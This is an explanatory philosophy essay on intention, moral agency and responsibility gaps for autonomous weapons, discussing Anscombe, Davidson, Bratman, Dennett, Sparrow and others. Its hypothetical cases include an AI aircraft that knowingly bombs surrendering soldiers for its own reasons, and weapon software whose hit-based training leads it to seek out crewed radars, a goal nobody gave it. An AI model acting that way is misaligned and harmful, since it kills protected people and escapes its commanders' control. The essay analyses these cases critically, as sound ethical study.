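# Machine moral agency and the intentions of commanders and machines in lethal decisions

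## Intention, moral agency and the chain of decisions behind a strike

Armed forces already use weapons that find and attack targets on their own. A commander who sends one out decides to use force, but leaves part of the choice of target to its sensors and software. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a machine can be a moral agent, a being that can itself act rightly or wrongly. They also disagree about what the commander still intends after handing over the selection of targets, and who should be held responsible when the weapon kills someone whom no person chose in advance.

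The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Several states use similar definitions. The weapon's sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The definition covers crude technology such as landmines, as well as certain loitering munitions, which wait over an area until a target appears. A remotely operated drone may fall outside it because, as A News explained in its report on the weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026, such a drone may leave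 every decision about targets and force to its human operator.

### A radar and a technician

A commander wants to send aircraft through enemy airspace. She orders an autonomous weapon to destroy any air-defence radar inside a box 10 km across during the next two hours. The weapon flies into the box, detects a radar whose signal matches its target profile, and destroys it, killing a technician who was working on it. The commander did not know that this radar existed or that anyone was working on it.

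Radars are a useful example because they are an easy case. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. These are military by nature and will still be military two hours later, so the weapon undoubtedly hit the right sort of object, but the puzzle about intention remains.

The lethal decision chain is the sequence of choices by people and machines that leads from a military aim to a particular death. Here it starts with headquarters, which wants its aircraft to get through and would be satisfied if the enemy crews all switched off their radars and left. The commander's order turns this aim into an intention to destroy radars. Her intention is general, because she means to strike whatever fits a description. A pilot who looks at one radar on a hilltop and fires at it has a particular intention, directed at that object.

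Engineers wrote the target profile earlier, perhaps years before. They intended the weapon to recognise a type of radar and were not thinking of this box or this afternoon. At launch, an operator intends to release this weapon. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at that moment, since nobody can assess the lawfulness of a strike after the weapon has started to select targets itself. The software then matches a radar to the profile. Each person in the chain acted with some intention, but none intended to destroy that particular radar or kill the man beside it.

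Some proponents of these weapons describe the last step, selecting the target, as a decision by the machine. The ICRC objects that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack always belongs to a human. That is hard to fault as a statement about who must obey the law, but it leaves open how to describe the selection, because no human chose which radar in the search area to strike.

### What an intention is

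In *Intention* (1957), a short book that shaped most later work on the subject, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" might reply that a face at the window made them jump. That reply gives a cause rather than a reason, so the knocking was not intentional. The question also does not apply if the person can truthfully say "I did not know I was doing that".

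An act can have several true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them, so the wording of a question about intention matters, as the extracts in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* show. A man sawing wood may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Similarly, the commander can say why she is destroying radars, but if someone asks why she is destroying the radar that a technician is repairing, she can reply that she did not know she was.

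Anscombe also imagined a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He cannot see the building and gets no reports, so he must settle every point in the right order from his (superhuman) imagination. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) takes the example to show that an agent is someone who settles what to do next, so the man giving orders builds the house, rather than the workmen who carry the doors. On that reading, the destruction of a radar in the box is the commander's doing, because she settles the place, the time and the type of target. But she deliberately leaves open which radar is destroyed, and a sensor match probably does not settle that in Özaltun's sense, which involves practical reasoning about what to do.

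When orders and events don't match, the fault can lie with either. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, recalls Anscombe's comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket differ, the shopper should change the basket, while the detective should correct his list. An order is like the shopper's list. If the weapon had hit a bus, the mistake would lie in the strike, and rewriting the order to include buses would not correct it.

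Donald Davidson put causes back into the story. On his account, as Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets it out, a person does A with the intention of doing B when three conditions hold:

- she has a favourable attitude towards doing B;
- she believes that by doing A she will do B;
- this attitude and this belief cause her to do A, and cause it in the right way.

People often have several reasons for what they do, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports Davidson's argument that only a causal link can single out the one they acted on. The commander may want to protect her aircraft and also be curious about a new weapon. Which of these reasons she acted on depends on which one caused her to give the order.

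The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define. Berkich describes a traveller, Smith, who boards a plane marked "London", meaning to go to England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, until a hijacker diverts it to London, England. Smith's reasons cause him to board, and he reaches England, but by accident. Likewise, a missile might lose its guidance and fall by chance on a radar inside the box. The commander would get the result she wanted without carrying out her intention.

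Davidson at first thought he could explain intending to do something later in terms of acting with an intention. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he conceded that he had been wrong and that intending had come to seem the basic notion on which the others depend. A person can intend to write a review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to explain.

Michael Bratman started from these cases. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he wrote that people are planning creatures and that intentions are typically parts of plans. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises his theory as also holding that an intention resists reconsideration and prompts further thought about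 means. Once the commander has decided to open a corridor for her aircraft, she stops debating whether to do it and works out how.

Plans are usually partial, and someone has to fill in the details as circumstances change. In an ordinary chain of command, a subordinate does this and forms his own intentions in doing so. A pilot who picks a radar to strike, for example, intends to hit that radar. With an autonomous weapon, the order stays partial until the strike, and the software supplies the missing detail by finding a match.

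Bratman gives an example close to the commander's position. A player steers two "missiles" in two video games at once, one with each hand, each aimed at its own target. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He knows this, but tries for both to improve his chances of hitting one. Through skill he hits target 1, and he seems to have done so intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry he must also have intended to hit target 2. He would then have held two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational. Since his strategy is not irrational, Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing, if they intended something suitably related.

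By the same reasoning, the commander may have destroyed this radar intentionally even though she intended only to destroy whatever radars were there. The analogy is limited, however, because the commander may see nothing after the launch. Bratman's player watches the target and steers by what he sees, which is a large part of why the hit seems to be his doing.

### The technician's death

The technician raises a different problem from the radar, because the commander may well have expected that someone would be near it. A foreseen side effect is a result that an agent expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Under Anscombe's test, a person cannot do one thing with the intention of bringing about another if she accepts that it will fail to do so. The commander would have no reason to launch if she accepted that the strike would not silence any radars. She would still launch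 if she accepted that it would not harm any technicians, so the technician's death was not part of her aim.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her definition, that answer does not make the poisoning intentional, but she immediately asks whether a man can determine his intentions merely by saying what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pumper who learns of the poison and carries on for pay. It concludes that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. The disagreement is partly about the word "intentionally", and neither source treats his indifference as an excuse.

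Anscombe applied the distinction to war in a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to give President Truman an honorary degree. She wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, but that attacking munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as possible is not, even if the attacker knows that some innocent people are certain to die. The doctrine of double effect, which permits causing some proportionate harms as side effects even though intending them would be wrong, rests on this contrast. Anscombe added a condition on such attacks, which God and the Good Life also reprints, that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder."

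That condition matters greatly for anyone who launches an autonomous weapon. A commander who does not know which radar the weapon will hit cannot weigh the harm of that particular strike. She can only consider the possibilities beforehand, so any judgment of her must rest mostly on how well she did that. The ICRC similarly concludes from the law that she must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. That may be feasible in a 10 km box of empty desert, but probably not over a town.

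### Whether the weapon intends anything

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, so beliefs and hopes have it as well as intentions. John Searle, the American philosopher who did most to press the distinction between original and derived intentionality, argued that thoughts have the original kind and words the derived kind. A thought about a radar is about that radar in its own right, whereas the word "radar" on a page is about radars only because people use it that way. On this view, a target profile has derived intentionality, like a word, because engineers made it about radars.

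Berkich extends the contrast from meaning to action. A sceptic can say that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. Lynne Rudder Baker argued for this view in 1981. On her account, forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing the thought. That thought requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can provide. Computers have only third-person information, so they cannot act.

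Berkich answers that the argument's standard is too strict even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree. If he had to think "I shall climb this tree" first, the tiger would catch him. Davidson's conditions don't require such a thought, and Berkich suggests that the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity went some way towards meeting them. Mission control gave the rovers a destination, and they built maps and compared routes by obstacles and slope. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that showing a computer can have beliefs and attitudes at all takes further argument. Like the rovers, the radar weapon takes its goal from people and finds the details by sensor, and the same further argument is needed to show that it can have beliefs and attitudes.

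The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for some inner fact, beyond a system's behaviour, that would show whether it really has beliefs. He used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as having beliefs and goals wherever doing so predicts its behaviour. One can predict a chess program's moves, for example, by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. A radar crew takes the same stance when it switches off its transmitter because the weapon overhead "is looking for signals", and doing so may save the crew's lives. Dennett held that a system which is reliably predictable in this way has beliefs in the only sense that matters. He applied this to human minds too, because he thought natural selection gave them their purposes much as engineers give a machine its purposes.

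The intentional stance is useful for describing weapons, but it lets us attribute desires even to a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Someone who says that the weapon wanted to destroy the radar may be right in Dennett's sense, but that doesn't show that the weapon did anything wrong or that anyone could sensibly blame it.

### Causing, acting and being to blame

When people call someone "responsible" for a death, they confuse causation, moral agency and moral responsibility. A landslide can cause a death, but a moral agent's action can also be right or wrong as her own. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for the outcome. Someone who acts wrongly under a threat may still be a moral agent and deserve little blame.

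There are also many levels between a landslide and a moral agent. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places a spider's goal-directed activity above involuntary movement and below intentional action, with the acts of self-conscious agents higher still. Baker herself, in later work that Berkich discusses, allowed that dogs and infants are minimal agents, which act from their own point of view but cannot reflect on their reasons or answer for them. A weapon that hunts radars might reach the spider's level but no higher. Its selection of a target would then be more than mere mechanism, but the weapon could not be blamed for it.

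People can also be to blame for harm they did not intend. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who kills someone by accident and is rightly blamed for it. The commander could therefore be to blame for the technician's death, without having intended it, if she launched carelessly. If she took every reasonable care and the death still seems to call for blame, there may be no one who deserves it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

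The ICRC takes two positions that are slightly in tension. It insists that the people who use a weapon must comply with the law, since the weapon cannot, and it warns that handing over life-and-death decisions diminishes those people's moral agency. Holding both positions requires limiting what they hand over. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* accordingly asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and what the weapon eventually does in a specific attack.

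### How intentions come apart

That connection can loosen even if the weapon works perfectly. In the radar case, the commander wanted radars destroyed, and the machine chose a particular one she never had in mind. That is the only gap between her intention and the result. How much it matters depends on how much the things that fit her description vary. Any radar in the box would have served her purpose, and she would probably endorse the choice afterwards. If her order had covered "armed men", she might be horrified by some of the matches.

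A machine may also pursue an aim that the commander did not have. Suppose that engineers trained the weapon's software by rewarding confirmed hits, and that hits were easier to confirm on radars with people around them. The weapon might then come to prefer radars with crews, which would put the technicians in greater danger. Each strike would comply with the order, yet the best way to predict the weapon's behaviour would be to ascribe to it a goal that nobody gave it. This differs from a weapon that mistakes a bus for a radar, which is pursuing the commander's aim badly. Whether the preference for crews is the machine's own aim or a defect left by its makers depends on whether one accepts Dennett's view or Searle's.

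Finally, a person may adopt the machine's choice without reasons of their own. This happens most easily with a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves formal approval to a human. The ICRC keeps such tools outside its definition of autonomous weapons because a person must still act on the proposal before force is used. Suppose that an officer approves the radar at the top of a list. If asked why, he might say that it covers the route the aircraft will take, and then the choice is fully his by either Anscombe's or Davidson's standards. He might instead say only that the system listed it. Anscombe noticed that answers of this type are awkward, and gave "I put it down because he told me to" as a case in which the line between a reason and a mere cause is not sharp.

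An approval on paper therefore shows less about intention than it seems to. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area of desert after studying what is there may understand what she is doing better than an officer who approves a listed target he knows nothing about. To judge which of them a real case resembles, we need to know what the people involved saw and thought before the strike. A News notes that public information does not always establish even how far humans took part in an individual attack.

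## Sparrow's thought experiment: a machine that kills surrendering soldiers

In the radar example, the weapon did what the commander wanted, although she had not picked the radar herself. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a weapon that kills surrendering soldiers, which no decent commander would order. He used the case to argue that such weapons cause deaths for which no one is responsible, and that armed forces should therefore not use them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject that conclusion but call his argument the most important one against these weapons.

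In Sparrow's case, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. They are no immediate threat to anyone. The aircraft did not mistake its target, and its orders were clear. It fully understood the situation and knew what its bombs would probably do. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it meant to frighten the enemy troops who were watching, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy had recently destroyed. None of these reasons would justify the killing. A human who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

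Sparrow's aircraft correctly recognizes that the soldiers are surrendering, and in killing them it pursues an aim that its commander does not have. Her order was general but did not cover men who had surrendered, and she did not foresee and accept their deaths as a side effect. If a drone with orders to attack legitimate targets mistook the surrendering men for a unit that was still fighting, it would be pursuing its commander's aim badly, like the weapon that mistakes a bus for a radar.

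An endnote brings Sparrow's vengeful robot closer to real engineering. In it, Sparrow explains that the machine's "reasons" are how an observer would interpret it, using Dennett's intentional stance. The machine itself may only perform a calculation that weighs battlefield factors against each other. Engineers might well program a weapon to preserve friendly forces, damage enemy morale and collect data on new bombs, and those objectives could together favour bombing prisoners. Philosophers dispute whether such a calculation amounts to acting for a reason. The endnote also creates a problem for Sparrow, because it traces the machine's supposed ends back to objectives that people wrote.

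### The argument step by step

Sparrow's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A war is just only if someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for each death in it.
2. For the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, the candidates are the people who programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon.
3. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
4. The officer is not responsible, if the weapon really chose its own target.
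5. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So no one is responsible for these deaths.
7. A weapon that typically causes such deaths has no place in a just war, so using it is wrong.

Sparrow grants that accidents happen in every war and that some deaths are no one's fault. The word "typically" matters because he objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths the usual result, so one freak massacre would not establish his conclusion.

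Simpson and Müller credit the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in a 2004 article. Matthias applied it to any technology that adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what it will do. A spam filter that learns from its users might create a gap in his sense. Sparrow's gap also requires a weapon that acts on reasons and, to some extent, chooses its own ends.

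### Why someone should answer for each death

Sparrow defends his opening premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He adds that the rules of war assume there are people who can obey or break them, and that wars would become much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He finds the same fault in anti-personnel mines, since the soldiers who lay them take no responsibility for who in particular gets killed.

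Sparrow anticipates a reply based on mines and nuclear bombs. People readily blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths it causes, because the user should expect civilians to die and there is no one else to blame. He thinks neither may be true of an autonomous weapon. Whether he is right depends largely on what the weapon's commander has reason to expect.

Simpson and Müller think that what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Artillery kills people whom the gunners never see, and only someone nostalgic for medieval chivalry would now condemn it for that. They expect robots to become equally familiar. They may well be right about disrespect, but being used to robots would not explain to a family why their son was killed after he had surrendered.

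### The programmers and the commander

Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers for this unintended behavior only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it out anyway takes on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

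The endnote weakens this defence. If the programmers programmed the weapon to damage enemy morale and included no rule protecting people who surrender, their design caused the massacre, and careful testing would probably have revealed the problem. They escape blame only if the weapon developed its tendency to kill surrendering soldiers later, in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. That could happen, but it makes the case much narrower than it first appears.

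Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow accepts this approach for artillery. An officer knows that shells can land off target, takes that risk by ordering the guns to fire, and is responsible for the people the shells kill. If an autonomous weapon were merely hard to predict, the same would apply to it.

But Sparrow thinks autonomy must mean more than unreliability, because militaries advertise these weapons as smart and expect them to hit the right target more reliably than dumb ones. He takes it to mean that the weapon makes choices that its orders influence but do not determine. The more the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer, until at some point it is not fair at all. Sparrow does not say where that point lies, and he admits that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious".

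Some philosophers have replied by spelling out what control over a weapon amounts to. On their definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at six o'clock meets both conditions. She controls the destruction of the compound, although she never touches the weapon. Suppose Sparrow's commander, by contrast, ordered the aircraft to patrol a region and attack enemy forces. If the morning had gone slightly differently, the same order might have led it to other targets, or its calculation might have favoured taking prisoners, so she does not control whether this column dies.

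She does control the broader matter of whether the weapon is out on patrol, where it may bomb something or nothing. If she gives the order, it goes on patrol, and if she does not, it stays in its hangar. The words "out on patrol" are essential because every weapon, launched or not, bombs either something or nothing. So she controls the launch, with the risk that comes with it.

Defenders of this reply conclude that she is responsible for imposing the risk, but not for this particular bombing. Alternatively, a looser definition of control might cover the bombing. Or a person might be responsible for a result she could no longer control if it resulted from something she did control, as with a drunk driver who can no longer avoid a crash.

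They support their answer with the example of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. He does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The commander differs from him because she neither wants an innocent person to die nor knows that one will. They also use a better comparison, in which the head of a mountain rescue service sends a team on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and one of the rescuers die. The head of the service may have decided correctly, but she is still answerable for her decision, which is weaker than being to blame and means that she has to explain it and perhaps apologise.

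If the commander were answerable, the dead soldiers' relatives could question her. She could explain why she launched the weapon, but not why it killed their sons. Sparrow thought they had a right to know both.

Foresight may matter more than control here. Sparrow condemns weapons that typically cause deaths for which no one is responsible. But if a type of weapon typically kills prisoners, commanders will soon learn of it, and anyone who launches one after that will be to blame on almost any theory. This is the unscrupulousness that Anscombe warned about. If a massacre instead happens unexpectedly after years of good results, perhaps nobody is to blame, but then it looks like one of the accidents that Sparrow accepts. His argument works only if such massacres are typical of the weapon and commanders still can't foresee them, and it is hard to see how that could last. He might answer that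 learning weapons go wrong in a new way each time, so commanders foresee trouble in general but never the particular atrocity. But an artillery officer can be responsible for a stray shell without knowing in advance where it will land.

### Punishing a machine

If the weapon really made the choice, a court might try the weapon. Sparrow considers whether the court could punish it by docking any wages it earned, locking it up, sending electric shocks through the sensors that register damage, or destroying it. Destroying the machine might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he doubts that any of these penalties would be punishment. In his view, it must be possible to punish anyone who is morally responsible, and punishment has to make the offender suffer.

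The machine's suffering must also matter morally. Suppose the court later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If the court had really punished the first machine, people would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation, which nobody feels about a machine whose gears need oil.

Sparrow leaves open whether some future machine could suffer in this sense, though he believes none will. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death. The army would lose its reason for building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives.

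Miller (2025) agrees that machines cannot be punished. He holds that AI systems feel no pain and care about nothing. In his view, they also have no intentions, only functional states comparable to those of the human immune system, so they cannot be criminally liable.

The weak point in Sparrow's argument is the link between punishment and suffering. He concedes in an endnote that if punishment aims to educate and reform offenders, it may not have to hurt them. Condemning a machine that felt nothing might then serve a purpose, if the machine could follow a judge's account of what it had done wrong, accept it, and act differently as a result. Retraining a weapon to stop bombing prisoners is different because the weapon doesn't have to understand anything, just as a car doesn't when a mechanic adjusts its brakes.

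Sparrow's remarks about child soldiers suggest that fitness for punishment depends on understanding rather than on the capacity to feel pain. He says that children are not fit for punishment because they cannot grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. A weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot grasp that meaning either, and nobody has reason to put one on trial. But the aircraft in the thought experiment had "full knowledge of the situation". If it knew that the men had surrendered and understood why that should have protected them, it begins to look like something people could blame. Sparrow names Dennett as the most serious defender of the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

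### Between a tool and an agent

The thought experiment therefore requires a weapon autonomous enough that its choice no longer counts as the commander's, but not so fully an agent that the blame falls on the weapon. Sparrow believes such a weapon is possible. He describes a "grey area", blurred at both ends, between full moral agents and objects that play only a causal part in a death. It contains beings that have ends of their own but are not developed enough to be fully responsible. He places child soldiers there, and expects autonomous weapons to enter it but not get beyond it.

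Child soldiers also show that the difficulty is lack of control, not simply unreliability. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but whoever sends the child does not control whether he does something else instead.

Simpson and Müller accept that the grey area exists and that people die in it without anyone being fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller deny that the same holds for child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda, armed them and led them into massacres, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a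 dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it. A driving instructor who lets a learner drive alone is not excused because the learner could nearly drive.

This is a good reply. A commander who deploys a weapon does something similar to what Kony did when he armed his recruits and sent them out, which the boys' parents did not do to their sons. Unlike Kony, the commander does not want unjust killings, but the driving instructor has no bad intentions either and is still to blame.

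The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further and argues that the idea of such an in-between weapon is incoherent. If a machine makes genuine decisions, he thinks, it is an agent and we should treat it as responsible for them. If it does not, its "decisions" are really those of the many people whose rules and choices went into it, and we face the familiar problem of dividing responsibility for what people do together. This distinction seems too sharp. A six-year-old who decides to hit his sister has made a real decision but is not fully responsible for it. The dogs that Baker counted as minimal agents are also hard to place in either category.

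Sparrow's argument has a problem even if the grey area exists. He claims that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for what it does. This is most plausible for fully autonomous agents, who have in some sense chosen their own ends, but a weapon in the grey area is not fully autonomous. In an endnote, he calls the claim an oversimplification and allows that other people can share responsibility, for instance because they created the circumstances in which the agent acted. The machine's partial autonomy might then reduce the commander's responsibility without removing it. It need not even reduce it, since there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. If an officer sends out a soldier with a record of killing prisoners and the soldier does it again, both may be fully to blame.

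### A weapon as a product with a failure rate

Sparrow put the weapons of 2007 well below the grey area. Simpson and Müller propose judging machines with goals fixed by their makers as we judge bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability it ought to have, given its cost, its value, and who would suffer if it failed. For example, a bridge might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, under vehicles of up to 5 tons.

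If someone drives a 7-ton truck onto the bridge and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, it may be no one's fault, because making it strong enough for that flood would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

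Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for a weapon in the same way. Public authorities must regulate its design, engineers must build it to the required standard, and commanders must use it only under the specified conditions. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the unjust deaths that result. But if the standard allows the weapon to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and everyone has done their duty, no one is to blame for that non-combatant's death. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame and argue that using the weapon can still be permissible.

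Simpson and Müller set two conditions. A force that includes these weapons must pose a lower risk of unjust death to non-combatants than an all-human force would, and the risk it poses must be as low as technology allows. They think that some weapons will meet both, most obviously in places where civilians rarely go, such as under water or in nearly uninhabited country.

One objection is that the weapons shift risk unfairly, because the army that owns them keeps its soldiers safe while civilians on the other side remain in danger. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. This reduces the expected deaths to 11, but it is objectionable because it endangers a million people for the benefit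 of the rest. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half. This reduces the expected deaths to 10 and makes no one worse off, although the benefit is unequal. Weapons that meet the two conditions resemble this second policy.

The comparison with products suits the drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters. Its makers can measure how often it makes this mistake, and the standard can include surrendering soldiers among the people the drone must spare. If human pilots wrongly killed five in every thousand surrendering soldiers and the drone killed one, Sparrow could point out that a court can try the pilots but has no one to try for the drone's mistake. That is a real loss, but a soldier who may have to surrender would probably still choose to face the drone.

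The comparison does not fit the aircraft in Sparrow's example, which recognised the surrender and bombed the men anyway. A standard could still limit how often a weapon does that. But if the weapon can revise its own goals, past tests are a poor guide to its later behaviour.

### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Miller argues that there is no moral responsibility gap, because several people can be responsible together. On his account, people act jointly when each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is then responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently planting a bomb. Analysts confirm the report using drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They kill the man together, and all of them are morally responsible for his death.

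The massacre of the surrendering soldiers does not quite fit this account. The politicians, officers and engineers behind the weapon may have shared the aim of defeating the enemy, but none of them aimed to kill prisoners. Miller instead bases their responsibility on what they knew. The authorities are responsible for the unjust harm the weapon does if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that its behaviour was dangerously unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. Responsibility therefore again depends mostly on foresight, and the appeal to collective responsibility mainly adds to the number of people who should have foreseen the harm.

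The more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each to point to someone else. Miller's remedy is to write specific duties into their jobs beforehand. If an analyst has a duty to verify targets and does not, the analyst is responsible afterwards. He would also prohibit weapons that no one can override once they are active, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. He thinks some weapons that act on their own but allow a person to intervene may be acceptable under strict conditions. If an operator saw such a weapon turn towards the surrendering column, had time to stop it and did nothing, the operator would be an obvious person to put on trial.

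Sparrow foresaw proposals for human oversight but doubted that such oversight would last. He argued that armed forces would have strong reasons to do without the operator, because combat would become too fast for human decisions and enemies would attack the communication links. Miller himself describes engagements in which an operator could physically stop the weapon but would not have time to make an informed judgement. Such an operator would be convenient to blame despite having little real control.

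Other philosophers suggest that people might volunteer for responsibility. Since no one can foresee everything a learning weapon will do, it would be unfair to impose responsibility for all of it on designers or commanders. But they could knowingly accept it in advance, hoping that nothing goes wrong and agreeing to take the blame if it does. The choice has to be personal and cannot come automatically with a rank. Supporters call this a moral gambit, and they would allow it only for weapons that are not meant to kill, because with a lethal weapon the commander would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are protected from attack at all times. Soldiers may have given up that protection, but only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and not through a machine's unforeseen behaviour.

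Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, if no one answers for the deaths, or to the officer, if she must answer for something she could not control. An officer who freely agreed to take the blame would have less to complain about, which weakens part of his case. But she could agree to take the blame without deserving it, as a child does who owns up to something a sibling did. The objection to gambling with lives may also apply to ordinary artillery, since stray shells kill people whom nobody meant to hit. To single out autonomous weapons, supporters of the objection would have to show that the weapons' behaviour is much harder to foresee than where a shell will land.

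Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, is less worried that machines will acquire moral standing than that commanders will use them as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment. Competition with technologically capable adversaries makes this more likely because it makes hesitation look dangerous. Sparrow offered his argument as a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of war, but if an army uses them anyway, its officers could use the same argument to defend themselves, saying that the machine chose the target and they did not control it. Before accepting that defence, a court should ask what the officer knew about the weapon's earlier behaviour and what she did to keep it away from people who might surrender.

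## The soldier without moral motives: whether a machine can act for reasons

Sparrow's aircraft killed men whom the rules of war protect. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object even to a weapon that never breaks those rules, and they make their case by describing two human soldiers.

One soldier is a racist who has long wanted to kill people of a certain ethnicity but knows he would not get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighbouring state invades his country, and most of the invading soldiers belong to the group he hates. He enlists and kills scores of them. He spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow, but he kills each of these soldiers out of hatred.

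The other soldier is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He joins up to fight in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He obeys the rules, and he fights well because the harm he causes does not move him. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone uneasy about sending this man to war should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

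### Killing for the right reasons

Theologians and philosophers have long held that a just war requires a right intention. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas, drawing on Augustine, listed it with a just cause and the authority of a sovereign. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists the conditions for starting a war as just cause, right intent, legitimate authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. He asks whether a weapon that began hostilities without human oversight could meet them.

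Philosophers disagree about what right intention adds to this list. On one reading, it requires a state to plan to follow the other principles of just war while it pursues its cause. Critics answer that the success condition already covers this, presumably because a state succeeds in a just war only if it wins by just means. On another reading, right intention concerns the state's motives for going to war. Someone who reads it that way could object to the invasion of Iraq on the ground that the invaders wanted oil, even if they also prevented serious abuses. International law leaves out right intention, and some writers defend the omission because motives are hard to establish.

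The traditional requirement concerns a state's decision to fight, but Purves and his co-authors extend it to everything a soldier does during the war. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that traditional just war theory does not go that far, although Purves and his co-authors can cite Thomas Nagel and others in support. They also borrow an example in which a man gives Mary flowers. He acts generously if he wants to cheer her up, but spitefully if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. His purpose changes what sort of act it is, and a soldier's purpose might do the same.

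Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who decides whether people live or die in war should decide for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one has to take something as counting in favour of the act.
3. A machine cannot take anything as counting in favour of an act.
4. So a machine that decides to kill never does so for the right reasons, even if it kills exactly the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

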